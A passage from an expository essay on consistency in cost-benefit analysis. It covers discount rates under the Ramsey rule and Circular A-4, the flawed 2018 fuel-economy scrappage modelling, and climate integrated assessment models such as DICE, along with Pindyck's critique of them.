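Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which people discount the future merely because it is later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With η at 1.5, doubling someone's income cuts the value to them of another dollar by about two thirds. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) breaks the British government's rate of 3.5 per cent into a δ of 1.5 per cent plus an η of 1 multiplied by growth of 2 per cent. *A systematic review on the appropriate discounting rates for the economic evaluation of gene therapies* splits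 the 1.5 per cent into 0.5 for impatience and 1 for the risk of a catastrophe.

Under the rule, the discount rate rises with forecast growth. If δ is 1 per cent and η is 1.5, growth of 2 per cent a year gives a discount rate of 4 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent gives 16 per cent. Suppose a model forecasts that a new technology will raise growth from 2 per cent to 10 per cent for thirty years. Average income in the thirtieth year would then be 17.4 times today's instead of 1.8 times, a gain of 15.6 years of today's income. Discounted at 4 per cent, that gain has a present value of 4.8 years of today's income.

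That figure is inconsistent with the forecast behind it. Discounting at 4 per cent means valuing each extra dollar as if it went to people 1.8 times as rich as people today, but the benefit comes from assuming they will be 17.4 times as rich. The analyst has counted the extra wealth but ignored that it makes each further dollar less valuable.

Switching to 16 per cent overcorrects, giving only 0.18 years of income. The Ramsey rule is for small changes, and discounting at 16 per cent values even the first extra dollar as if people were already 17.4 times as rich. The sound method is to calculate people's welfare at each income level, using the same δ and η, and compare the two totals. This puts the gain at about 0.75 years of today's income, which the slow-growth rate overstates more than sixfold and the fast-growth rate understates fourfold.

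The growth forecast affects the harm side too. A loss of $1 million in thirty years has a present value of $308,000 at 4 per cent and $11,600 at 16 per cent. A harm team that keeps the slow-growth rate will therefore greatly overstate a fixed money loss in a fast-growing world. Many harms are not fixed sums, however, because richer people will pay more to avoid illness or death. If the value of avoiding a harm rises by ε per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income, its discount rate is roughly

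δ + (η − ε)g

With ε equal to 1, this gives 2 per cent under slow growth and 6 per cent under fast growth. With ε equal to 1.5, it gives 1 per cent in both cases. Two teams can choose consistent rates only if they agree on growth, η and how the value of the harm changes with income. Models that weigh growth from AI against the risk of catastrophe are very sensitive to these assumptions.

### The rates in Circular A-4

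According to Cordes, the Office of Management and Budget's first guidelines set a discount rate of 10 per cent, and the office cut it to 7 per cent in 1992. From 2003, the office asked agencies in *Circular A-4* to report results at both 3 and 7 per cent. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that the 3 per cent rate represents how people trade present consumption for future consumption, and the 7 per cent rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital. Using both rates causes no mismatch as long as each column uses one rate throughout.

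In April 2023 the office proposed a single default rate of 1.7 per cent. Cordes, one of eight official peer reviewers, agreed that the old rates were too high but thought nobody knew the right rate precisely enough to set it at 1.7 per cent. The data behind that figure also covered years in which the central bank had deliberately held interest rates down. Cordes suggested a default of 3 per cent, with a low alternative of 2 per cent and a high one of 4 or 5 per cent. The final version, issued in November 2023, set the default at 2 per cent. Bergeson and Hutton describe the method as almost identical to the one used in 2003, but with newer data.

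The draft also made a case for rates that decline over long periods, based on the same averaging problem that arises with uncertain adoption. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent, an analyst needs to average the two present values rather than the two rates, which average 4 per cent. The averaged present value corresponds to a single rate of 3.9 per cent for an effect next year and 1.7 per cent for an effect a century away. Cordes accepted that the literature offers some support for this approach but warned that the schedule of rates depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions about the uncertainty.

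The 2 per cent rate applied to most final rules only from 1 January 2025. On 31 January, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the new circular and reinstate the 2003 version, according to the text quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The office did so in February. EDGI, an environmental data group that favours the 2 per cent rate, reports that experts objected, citing the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which governs such guidance.

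The 2003 circular, with its rates of 3 and 7 per cent, remained the guidance for rules in 2026. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026), issued that March, updates the rates for decisions such as whether to lease or buy equipment, but explicitly excludes regulatory analysis. Anyone comparing a federal study from 2024 with one from 2026 therefore needs to put both on the same rate. This requires the yearly amounts, because nobody can convert a single present value to another rate without knowing when the gains and losses occur.

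### Carbon damage at its own rate

US agencies knowingly mixed discount rates when they valued carbon dioxide emissions. In 2010 a federal working group published estimates of the social cost of carbon at rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 per cent, but not 7 per cent. Agencies usually took the 3 per cent estimate as the central one. They added the resulting climate benefits to other benefits and costs, which they discounted at 3 per cent in one column and 7 per cent in another, so only the first column used a consistent rate.

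The second column could show a net gain for a rule that loses money every year. Suppose a rule costs companies $100 million a year for thirty years and prevents $80 million of carbon damage a year, valued in the year of each emission. Its net loss is $20 million a year. At 7 per cent the costs have a present value of $1,241 million, and at 3 per cent the climate benefits have a present value of $1,568 million, so the column shows a gain of $327 million. Discounting both at the same rate gives a loss of $392 million at 3 per cent or $248 million at 7 per cent.

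The working group had good reasons to reject 7 per cent for climate damage. That rate measures the return on private investment, while the group's models expressed damage as lost consumption, such as smaller harvests and worse health. Much of the loss will fall on people not yet born, and market interest rates mostly reflect people's choices about their own lifetimes. The 2003 circular also allowed agencies to test lower rates when a rule had important effects on future generations. Agencies published the consistent 3 per cent column beside the mixed one, so readers could check whether mixing the rates had changed the result.

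These are arguments for using a low rate for climate damage, but they don't justify using a higher one for everything else. A dollar of fuel savings in 2050 is worth the same as a dollar of climate damage in 2050 to the person who gains or loses it. Unequal rates also fail the test above, since the carbon estimates already express damage in dollars and allow for changes in its value over time.

The 7 per cent rate isn't the right correction for the costs either. If a rule displaces investment, society loses more than the sum that companies pay, because the investment would have produced a return. The Mercatus Center notes that a dollar of investment is generally worth more to society than a dollar of consumption. If a dollar of investment would have paid 7 cents a year forever, and people discount consumption at 3 per cent, it is worth $2.33 in lost consumption. The correction should therefore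 raise the total, but discounting future costs at 7 per cent gives a smaller total than discounting them at 3 per cent would. The correct method, which economists call the shadow price of capital approach, is to convert displaced investment into lost consumption and then discount everything at the consumption rate. Cordes considers it conceptually right but hard for agencies to apply consistently.

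The two sets of rates briefly converged in December 2023, when the EPA adopted new carbon estimates with a central near-term rate of about 2 per cent, close to the new default in *Circular A-4*. The return to 3 and 7 per cent would have separated them again, but President Trump had disbanded the working group in January 2025, and the EPA largely stopped giving carbon a dollar value. In 2026 it repealed most of its power plant limits without counting any climate damage against the savings, which had the same effect as discounting that damage at an infinite rate.

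## Component models joined without feedback: US fuel economy rules

In August 2018 the EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed to freeze fuel economy standards at their 2020 level. The standards set the average fuel economy that each manufacturer's new vehicles must reach, and under President Obama the agencies had planned to raise them every year until 2025. The agencies estimated that a freeze would make new cars cheaper but leave the country with 6 million fewer vehicles in 2029 than if the standards kept rising, although lower prices would normally increase the number of vehicles. This drop accounted for half of the freeze's estimated net benefit. It resulted from joining models that each covered one part of the car market and passed no prices back to one another.

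### How the agencies joined the models

The analysis started from NHTSA's existing compliance model, which calculates the cheapest set of technologies each manufacturer could add to meet a standard. The estimated cost per vehicle was nearly $1,900 higher under the rising standards than under the freeze. A new sales model then used the price to predict how many new vehicles people would buy, and a new scrappage model used it to predict how many old ones they would scrap.

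The idea behind the scrappage model is sound. When new cars become more expensive, some buyers choose used ones instead, which raises used car prices and makes owners more likely to pay for large repairs. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht. Freezing the standards should do the opposite and send more old cars to the scrapyard. Resources for the Future credited the agencies with trying to include the effect, which earlier official analyses had left out.

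The agencies' scrappage model did not include used-car prices. It was a regression, a formula fitted to past data, that related scrap rates to the price and fuel costs of new vehicles, the age of the old ones and the state of the economy. The agencies conceded in the Federal Register (2018) that the sales and scrappage models "do not dynamically interact". The sales model left out how many vehicles people already had, and the scrappage model left out how many new ones they bought. In most years the combined models projected two to four fewer used vehicles for every extra new one sold. The cumulative difference reached 6 million vehicles by 2029 and 7 million by 2033.

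### Why the fleet should have grown

In December 2018 Antonio Bento, an economist at the University of Southern California, and ten co-authors published a critique of the analysis in *Science*. Bento (2019), in *Written Testimony*, put the same case to a committee of Congress and attached the article. Four of the eleven then worked out the theory. Bento, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the Costs and Benefits of Fuel-Economy Standards*, use a simple model in which each household chooses a new car, a used car or no car, and every used car was once a new one. In the long run

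q_u = (1 − s) × q_n

where q_n is the number of new cars, q_u the number of used cars and s the share that owners scrap instead of repairing. That share falls when used cars are worth more.

The equation describes supply, but the number of cars must also match the number that households want at current prices. A freeze makes new cars cheaper, which reduces demand for used cars and lowers their prices too. Households that owned a car at the old prices have no reason to give it up at lower ones, and some households without a car will now buy one, so the total must rise. If owners scrapped so many cars that too few were left, buyers would bid up the price of used cars and owners would repair more of them. The agencies' models lacked this feedback, so nothing in them kept scrapping from leaving too few cars.

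Suppose, with invented numbers, that people buy 100 new cars in each period and owners later scrap 20 of them, which leaves 80 used cars and a fleet of 180. Freezing the standards makes new cars cheaper and raises sales to 101. If the scrap rate stays at 20 per cent, the fleet grows to 181.8. If owners scrap more because used cars are worth less, the fleet grows by less, but it cannot fall below 180. The agencies' ratio, taken here as three used cars lost for each new one gained, gives 77 used cars and a fleet of 178, so people own two fewer cars even though cars are cheaper.

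The agencies had defended their result in advance. They wrote that the two effects need not cancel, because first owners keep a new vehicle for about six and a half years, so the household that buys a new car is rarely the one that scraps an old car. That is true of individual households, but the used-car market connects them. The agencies had also tested the scrappage model on the years 2005 to 2015, and it came within 1 per cent of the real size of the fleet. This is weak support for the disputed prediction, because the 6 million vehicles were only 1.9 per cent of the fleet. The strongest influence in the model was the long trend towards more durable cars, so the model could follow that trend and still get the effect of new-car prices wrong.

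The agencies also cited research by Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem, two of the *Science* article's co-authors, who objected to this use of it. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2018), in *Comment on fleet turnover modeling in the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, explain that they had measured how scrap rates respond to used-car prices and had never estimated the effect of standards on fleet size. Their research implied that ignoring scrappage overstates the fuel savings from tighter standards by about 15 per cent. An effect of that size makes the fleet grow less under a freeze but is far too weak to make it shrink. They acknowledged that differences between consumers could in theory change the size of the effect, which existing research had not settled.

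### From missing cars to a safety gain

The missing cars mattered because the agencies assumed that a car of a given age covers the same distance each year whatever happens to the rest of the fleet. When the model scrapped a car, it also removed that car's journeys. Resources for the Future gives the example of a family that uses one car for commuting and an old one for errands. If the family scraps the old car, it will probably run its errands in the other one, but the agencies' model left those trips out. Honda complained of "phantom VMT" (vehicle miles travelled), according to the Center for Automotive Research's *Key Elements of the Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule*.

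Under the freeze, total driving in 2029 was 2.4 per cent lower than under the rising standards. Part of the fall came from the smaller fleet and part from the rebound effect in reverse, because people drive less when each mile costs more in fuel. The agencies forecast that the freeze would prevent 12,700 deaths over the lifetimes of vehicles built up to 2029, and they attributed a large portion of the safety benefits to people buying newer, safer cars. But in their own figures, deaths in 2029 fell by 2.5 per cent, almost exactly in line with miles driven, which suggests that safer cars contributed little. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that opposed the freeze, attributed 97 to 99 per cent of the forecast reduction in deaths to assumed changes in driving.

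The table compares the agencies' 2016 and 2018 accounts of NHTSA's standards, in billions of 2016 dollars discounted at 3 per cent. Both accounts give the effect of keeping the rising standards, so the effect of a freeze has the opposite sign.

| | 2016 analysis | 2018 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of technology** | −90.7 | −252.6 |
| **Crashes not due to the rebound effect** | 0 | −90.7 |
| **Crashes due to the rebound effect** | −1.8 | −106.8 |
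| **Value to drivers of the extra trips** | 9.3 | 167.9 |
| **Noise and congestion** | −4.3 | −51.9 |
| **Maintenance** | −5.2 | 0 |
| **Fuel saved, before tax** | 125.7 | 132.9 |
| **Climate damage avoided** | 27.8 | 4.3 |
| **Energy security, other pollution and refuelling time** | 26.8 | 20.6 |
| **Net benefit** | 87.6 | −176.3 |

In two years, a net benefit of $87.6 billion became a net loss of $176.3 billion. Of the $90.7 billion in the second row, $88.3 billion came from crashes in the additional used cars that, according to the model, people would keep under the rising standards. The other $2.4 billion came from the danger of lighter new vehicles. If the fleet is the same size with or without the freeze, the $88.3 billion falls to about zero.

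The rebound effect accounts for much of the 12,700 lives saved by the freeze but little of the net figure. The agencies doubled their estimate of the effect, assuming that a 10 per cent fall in the cost of driving a mile led to 2 per cent more driving instead of 1 per cent. This added crashes under the rising standards, but the agencies assumed that drivers who choose to travel more value the trips at least as much as the added risk, so they counted an equal benefit. Quoting the lives saved by the freeze without the lost trips therefore leaves out a loss that the agencies meant to offset the lives saved by less driving.

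### Other differences between 2016 and 2018

Part of the gap came from different baselines. The 2016 analysis compared the rising standards with a freeze from 2021, and the 2018 analysis with a freeze from 2020. The extra year added $30.5 billion to the cost of technology, about 12 per cent of the 2018 figure.

The agencies also disagreed about how to treat mandates in California and several other states that required manufacturers to sell a growing number of electric cars. In 2016 the EPA included these mandates in its baseline, since the cars would be on the road whatever the federal government did, and NHTSA left them out. This is one reason the EPA estimated technology costs of $34.6 billion for its parallel greenhouse gas standards, while NHTSA estimated $90.7 billion for its own standards. The EPA also estimated lower fuel savings, $91.5 billion against $125.7 billion, as expected if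 some of the savings came from the state mandates. The 2018 analysis used only NHTSA's model and left the mandates out.

Other changes raised the cost per vehicle. The 2018 analysis dropped some cheaper engine technologies, assumed higher costs for batteries and related parts, and, for 2021 to 2025, did not allow manufacturers to use surplus credits from one part of their fleet to cover a shortfall in another. It therefore predicted that 24 per cent of new vehicles would have to be full hybrids by 2025, compared with 2.6 per cent in the 2016 analysis. The *Science* article accepts that some of the new assumptions are plausible.

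The agencies counted only climate damage inside the United States, which cut the social cost of carbon from $48 a tonne to $7. The value of the avoided emissions fell from $27.8 billion to $4.3 billion.

### What the critics established

Bento and ten co-authors corrected two items in the 2018 account. They set the $88.3 billion gain from the smaller fleet to zero and restored the global value of carbon, which added $23.5 billion to the cost of a freeze. The corrections total $111.8 billion, the basis for the claim in the article's subtitle that the agencies discarded "at least $112 billion in benefits".

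Even after the corrections, the freeze had a net benefit of about $64 billion. It became a net loss only when they also lowered the 2018 cost of technology by 26 per cent. They had good reasons to think that cost was too high, and it would still be twice the 2016 figure after the cut, but they did not produce a new estimate. Their article shows that most of the claimed gain was unsound, and makes it likely, but does not prove, that the freeze would do more harm than good.

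The missing cars are a contradiction within the analysis, which officials should have wanted to remove whether they favoured or opposed the freeze. The choice between domestic and global damage is instead a dispute about whose losses a government should count. Most economists who study climate policy favour the global figure, but a reader who disagrees would subtract only the $88.3 billion for the missing cars, which leaves the freeze with a net benefit of $88 billion.

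The words "at least" depend on the expectation that a freeze would enlarge the fleet, which would turn the safety gain into a loss. But a larger fleet would also burn more fuel, cause more congestion and let people take more trips, and the critics expected these effects to largely offset one another. They did not rerun the agencies' model to check.

### Limits from a combined model

The follow-up paper gives analysts a way to catch such a contradiction without building a full model of the car market. Bento and colleagues take a standard that cuts fuel use per mile by 5 per cent and, following the 2018 proposal, assume that it reduces sales of new vehicles by 0.65 per cent. The true effect on the size of the fleet must lie between two extremes. In one, scrap rates don't change, and the used fleet eventually shrinks by the same 0.65 per cent. In the other, owners keep enough old cars to replace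 every lost sale, and the total fleet stays the same size.

| | Vehicles (millions) | Fuel used (billion gallons a year) | Road deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the tighter standard** | 250.0 | 100.0 | 23,000 |
| **Scrap rates unchanged** | 248.4 | 94.4 | 22,851 |
| **Old cars replace every lost sale** | 250.0 | 95.0 | 23,004 to 23,005 |
| **Estimated response of scrappage** | 248.9 to 249.2 | 94.6 to 94.7 | 22,898 to 22,931 |

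On the central estimate, the tighter standard prevents 69 to 102 deaths a year through its effect on the fleet, so a freeze would cause deaths, whereas the agencies estimated that it would prevent them. Even if an old car replaces every lost new-car sale, the standard causes only four or five extra deaths a year. That result hardly depends on how dangerous old cars are. The two figures differ by one death, although one assumes that used cars are about 1.5 times as deadly as new ones and the other assumes nearly twice.

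These limits leave out the rebound effect and changes in the size and weight of cars. They also depend on how many people give up owning a car when prices rise, and Bento and colleagues found almost no research on that. The paper establishes the direction of the effect on the fleet more firmly than its size. It gives no new net figure for the freeze and instead repeats the $64 billion figure.

### The 2020 rule and the later repeal

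The agencies revised both models before issuing the final rule in April 2020. They also held total driving, apart from the rebound effect, the same in every scenario, so the trips made in a scrapped car moved to other cars. *Summary of the Trump Administration's fatally flawed U.S. light-duty vehicle efficiency standards* (Isenstadt and Lutsey, 2020), a briefing from a research group that favours tighter standards, compares the old and new results for an identical freeze. With these changes, the freeze's estimated net effect went from a gain of $184 billion to a loss of $16 billion, in 2018 dollars. Savings from fewer crashes shrank by $133 billion and savings on technology by $116 billion, while the cost of extra fuel rose by $56 billion.

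The agencies dropped the freeze and let the standards rise by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 5 per cent. They estimated a net loss to the country of $13 billion at a 3 per cent discount rate and a net gain of $16 billion at 7 per cent, because manufacturers save on technology early and drivers pay for the extra fuel later. They concluded that the net benefits "straddle zero" and defended the rule mainly on the grounds that it would cost manufacturers and buyers less. According to NHTSA, the forecast of lives saved fell from 12,700 to 3,300. Isenstadt and Lutsey attribute about 2,620 of the 3,300 to people driving less.

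The agencies kept several of the disputed assumptions, including the doubled rebound effect and the domestic value of carbon. They also began counting all the costs of crashes on the extra trips but only 90 per cent of the offsetting benefit to drivers. The component models were still inconsistent about the same buyers. In the compliance model, buyers valued the first two and a half years of fuel savings, but in the sales and scrappage models they responded only to the purchase price. The higher price of a more efficient car therefore reduced sales, and its fuel savings did nothing to offset the loss.

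The standards have changed direction twice since then. NHTSA's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards for Model Years 2024–2026* (2022) raised them by 8 per cent a year for 2024 and 2025 and 10 per cent for 2026. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025) then proposed to weaken them for every model year from 2022 to 2031, and in 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. The EPA counted global damage from carbon emissions in 2016 and only domestic damage in 2018, and it now puts no dollar value on carbon damage.

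In 2025 Congress revoked California's permission for its latest electric-car mandate, so an analyst now has a better case for leaving that mandate out of the baseline than NHTSA had in 2018. Congress also cut the fine for missing NHTSA's standards to zero that year. If manufacturers would ignore a standard with no fine, weakening it saves them little on technology and costs drivers little in extra fuel. An analyst can assume that manufacturers would comply or that they would not, but must use the same assumption to estimate both the technology savings and the fuel costs.

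### The Clean Air Act with and without healthier workers

A missing feedback can also distort an estimate that covers only costs. In 2011 the EPA published a study comparing the United States from 1990 to 2020 with and without the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The EPA estimated that in 2020 the direct cost of compliance would be about $65 billion and the benefits about $2 trillion, mostly from preventing about 230,000 early deaths that year. It then estimated the amendments' effect on the whole economy with a model in which prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market.

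In the first run, the EPA entered only the costs. Companies spent money on pollution controls that they could have invested elsewhere, and national output in 2020 was about $110 billion, or half a per cent, lower than without the amendments. In the second run, the EPA also included the economic effects of cleaner air. Fewer workers died early or missed work through illness, and households spent less on medical care. Output was then about $5 billion higher than without the amendments.

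The $5 billion is too small in a $20 trillion economy to prove that the amendments made the country richer. The $115 billion difference between the runs is more useful, because it measures what an analyst omits by treating health as a benefit with no effect on production. The costs-only run estimates only the burden of compliance, so quoting it as the Act's effect on the economy leaves out the healthier workforce that the spending paid for.

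It would also be wrong to add the second run's gain to the $2 trillion, because the EPA's benefit estimate already includes lost working days and medical bills. Most of the $2 trillion is the value that people place on a lower risk of dying. Little of that value shows up in national output, since many of the people whose deaths cleaner air prevents have already retired. The second run therefore corrects the estimate of the Act's effect on production, but most of the Act's benefits have to be calculated separately.

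## One model for both sides: lessons from climate economics

The models behind the fuel economy analysis were inconsistent with one another because none of them passed its prices to the next. Since about 1990, climate economists have instead used integrated assessment models, which put the economy and the climate into one set of equations.

### How DICE works

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built the best known of these models, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE). The working paper *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) sets out the equations of a revised version and is the source of the figures here. The journal version (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) also changed the treatment of risk.

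DICE treats the world as one economy making one good. Output in each five-year step is

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is population, and A is productivity. Ω is the share of output lost to climate damage, and Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions. Without Ω and Λ, this would be a standard model of economic growth. Emissions follow from production:

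E = (σ × Y + other sources) × (1 − μ)

Y is output before damage and abatement, σ is the emissions per dollar of output, and μ is the share of emissions that policy removes. The emissions build up in the atmosphere and trap heat, and the oceans delay the warming. In the long run, each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the world by 3°C. Damage grows with the square of warming, T:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

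Warming of 3°C therefore costs 3.1 per cent of output, and 6°C costs 12.5 per cent. The cost of abatement is

Λ = θ × μ^2.6

where θ, the cost of removing all emissions, falls from 11 per cent of output in 2020 to 2.7 per cent in 2100. Removing half the emissions costs only about a sixth as much as removing all of them, because the cheapest cuts come first.

People consume part of the remaining output and invest the rest, which becomes the next period's capital. Damage leaves less to invest, so later output and emissions are lower. The model then finds the path of μ that gives the highest total welfare. It weights generations using a discount rate that follows the Ramsey rule and averages 3.9 per cent a year up to 2100.

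The table compares three of the model's scenarios. The abatement costs come from putting the reported control rates into the formula above.

| | Current policies | Policy with the highest welfare | Warming held to 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Emissions removed in 2100** | 10% | 76% | 99% |
| **Warming by 2100** | 3.8°C | 2.7°C | 2.0°C |
| **Damage in 2100, share of output** | 5.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| **Abatement cost in 2100, share of output** | under 0.01% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
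| **Present value of the gain over current policies** | – | $107 trillion | $83 trillion |

A single model like this automatically prevents several mismatches. The same economic output drives emissions, damage and the cost of abatement, so nobody can assume fast growth for one and slow growth for another. Every policy is compared with the same baseline, which continues today's policies, with an average carbon price of about $6 a tonne. One welfare function weighs the money spent on abatement now against the damage avoided later.

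The model's feedback loop, in which damage reduces emissions, matters less than its shared inputs. Suppose damage took 5 per cent of output permanently and people kept saving the same share of their income. Capital would end up about 7 per cent smaller and output before damage about 2 per cent smaller, so emissions would also fall by about 2 per cent. The loop would matter more if warming did far more damage than DICE assumes.

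A single model can still leave an effect out of its benefits or costs. DICE includes the cost of burning less coal and oil but not the benefit of preventing illness through cleaner air, an omission that Barrage and Nordhaus list. This makes cutting emissions look less worthwhile than it is.

### The social cost of carbon as a difference between two runs

To calculate the social cost of carbon, a modeller runs the baseline, adds a pulse of emissions in one year, and runs the model again with everything else unchanged. The extra carbon dioxide makes later years slightly warmer and consumption slightly lower. The modeller discounts each year's lost consumption back to the year of the pulse, adds up the losses and divides by the size of the pulse:

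SCC = (1 / ΔE) × Σ [C₀(t) − C₁(t)] / (1 + r)^t

Here ΔE is the pulse, and C₀ and C₁ are consumption without and with it. DICE uses a welfare-based version of this formula, which divides the welfare lost from one more tonne by the welfare gained from one more dollar of consumption.

The subtraction is sound because the two runs differ only in the pulse. But an error in a shared input doesn't cancel out, because the inputs determine how much harm a tonne does. Suppose a pulse of a billion tonnes warms the world by 0.00045°C. In a year when the world is already 2°C warmer and output is $200 trillion, the damage formula gives an extra loss of $1.25 billion, or $1.25 a tonne. In a year at 3°C and $400 trillion, the loss is $3.74 a tonne.

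The social cost of carbon therefore depends on the path the modeller starts from. For a tonne emitted in 2020, DICE gives $61 under current policies and $53 under the policy with the highest welfare, which keeps the world cooler. The discount rate matters far more. The figure is $33 at a constant rate of 5 per cent, $87 at 3 per cent, $170 at 2 per cent and $429 at 1 per cent.

An analyst who multiplies someone else's emissions forecast by a published social cost of carbon also adopts the growth path and discount rate used to calculate that cost. The IMF team did this when it applied $39 a tonne to AI's emissions.

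### Three models with common inputs

The federal working group behind the official US estimates of the social cost of carbon used three models: DICE, PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) and FUND (Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution). Because the models were built on different assumptions about the future, the group standardised the main inputs. It ran all three with the same scenarios for population, income and emissions, the same discount rates and the same probability distribution for climate sensitivity, which is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), a review the group requested, notes that each model kept its own distributions for other uncertain quantities.

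The results still differed widely. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the group's 2010 report gave an average of about $28 a tonne for DICE, $30 for PAGE and $6 for FUND. The group weighted the models equally and got $21. At 5 per cent, FUND's average was below zero, meaning that an extra tonne did slightly more good than harm. New versions of the models raised the central figure to $33 in 2013.

The models disagreed partly because their climate equations differed, even though they used the same climate sensitivity. The National Academies' *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016) lists differences in how the models turn trapped heat into temperature, treat gases other than carbon dioxide and represent climate feedbacks, and in the length of their time steps. The damage equations differed too. DICE has one curve for the whole world, while FUND adds up separate effects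 on sectors such as farming and forestry in each region.

Rose, Diaz and Blanford (2017) traced the gaps to individual components by running controlled experiments on all three models and comparing the results at each intermediate step. This kept differences in temperature from being mistaken for differences in damage. PAGE tended to produce the highest averages and the most extreme outcomes. DICE came next, and FUND had the lowest averages and included cases in which emissions were beneficial. Some of the differences came from how the modellers had implemented an equation rather than from scientific disagreement.

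That finding weakens the case for averaging. An average at least makes use of several judgements when a gap between models reflects real uncertainty about the climate, but if the gap comes from a programming choice, it is better to correct that choice. Harmonising the inputs made it easier to see that the components were causing the disagreement, but could not show which component was right.

### Pindyck's criticism and the replies

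Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls these models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis" because modellers can choose important inputs almost freely (*Climate Change Policy*, 2013). Using such models, Nordhaus had estimated the social cost of carbon at about $20 or less, and the British economist Nicholas Stern at more than $200. According to Pindyck, each would have reached roughly the other's result with the other's inputs. Stern used a much lower discount rate, and the two also made different assumptions about abatement costs, warming and damage.

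Pindyck's strongest criticism concerns the damage function, which turns warming into lost output. No economic theory gives its shape, and there are no data on economies after decades at 5°C of warming. Modellers pick a convenient curve and set its parameters to give small losses at 2 to 4°C. Nordhaus justified one such choice by citing a range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, but the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of similar models.

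The loss that DICE's current damage function gives for high warming depends heavily on the function's assumed shape. The 3.12 per cent loss at 3°C is the sum of 1.62 percentage points from published studies, 1 point for tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and 0.5 points that Barrage and Nordhaus added by judgement for everything else. All three parts grow with the square of warming, so the judgemental part reaches 2 points at 6°C. If that part instead grew with the sixth power of warming, it would reach 32 points, and the total loss at 6°C would be 42 per cent of output instead of 12.5 per cent. The two curves agree at 3°C and differ by less than 0.2 points at 2°C, so one could hardly tell them apart using past data. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that they calibrated the function only for warming of 1 to 4°C.

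Pindyck also thinks that warming is more likely to slow growth than to take a fixed share from each year's output. The difference is large over long periods, because a loss of 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would leave output nearly 8 per cent lower after eighty years. Two studies, each of well over a hundred countries, found that hotter years reduced growth. In DICE, warming slows growth only weakly, by lowering investment.

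A similar objection about climate sensitivity is now somewhat weaker. In a simple model Pindyck uses, sensitivity equals λ₀ / (1 − f), where λ₀ is the warming without feedbacks and f is the strength of the feedbacks. If λ₀ is 1.2°C, raising f from 0.6 to 0.8 doubles the sensitivity from 3 to 6°C, so a small uncertainty about f becomes a large one about warming. Studies available in 2013 put the chance of a sensitivity above 7°C at about 5 per cent, and Pindyck thought even that overstated what scientists knew. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put the very likely range at 2 to 5°C.

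The usual defence of the models is that their assumptions are explicit, so anyone can change one and see how the results change. Barrage and Nordhaus did this with a damage function, drawn from work by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, in which 3°C of warming reduces output by 9 per cent, about three times the standard figure. The social cost of carbon rose from $53 to $132, and the best policy held warming in 2100 to 1.9°C instead of 2.7°C. It is useful for a minister to know that the recommended target depends this heavily on the damage estimate.

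Pindyck would reply that such a test shows how the answer depends on the curve but not which curve is true. In a later passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), Pindyck argues that putting probability distributions on the uncertain parameters doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody knows the correct equations. Pindyck prefers a simple test of the main parameters to thousands of random simulations, which may look more scientific than they are.

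The models also leave out catastrophe, which Pindyck considers the main reason for strict climate policy. He proposes an approach like the one analysts used for nuclear war during the Cold War. Economists and climate scientists would agree on plausible probabilities for a climate catastrophe and plausible losses from it, then calculate what avoiding it is worth. Experts would have to judge the probability, the loss and the discount rate, so this method is no less subjective than DICE, but people would be less likely to mistake its result for a precise measurement.

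The two sides are closer in practice than Pindyck's language suggests. Pindyck supports cutting emissions as insurance, and sees a case for a carbon tax at the government's $21 or $33 as a first step, to be adjusted as knowledge improves. The dispute does establish, however, that a model's internal consistency is not evidence that its damage function is accurate.

### Separate modules with shared uncertainty

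The National Academies' 2017 review suggested keeping specialist models but requiring them to use consistent assumptions. It divided the calculation into four modules: population, income and emissions; climate; damage; and discounting. Experts in each field could build and update their own module, and the government would run the modules as a chain.

In each run, the computer draws one possible future from the ranges of uncertainty, such as one with fast income growth, high emissions and a sensitive climate. The climate module turns those emissions into warming, the damage module applies that warming to the same population and income, and the discounting module uses the same income growth to set the discount rate. The computer then repeats the run with a pulse of emissions added. It finds the loss from the pulse in each future before averaging across thousands of futures. Benefits and harms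 therefore rise and fall together wherever they have a common cause.

Such a chain of modules can omit feedback between them, such as the effect of damage on later output and emissions, which DICE includes. The National Academies call this the main disadvantage of modules and recommend adding any feedback that proves large enough to change the estimate. The 2 per cent fall in emissions suggests that the omission has little effect when damage is moderate, and specialists can put far more detail into each module.

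Kevin Rennert and colleagues carried out much of this plan in a 2022 article in *Nature*. Their model, GIVE, used probabilistic projections of population, income and emissions, and added up four kinds of damage: harm to farming, harm to health from heat and cold, energy costs and coastal damage. At a near-term discount rate of 2 per cent, its average estimate was $185 a tonne, compared with the government's figure of $51 at the time. The 5th and 95th percentiles were $44 and $413.

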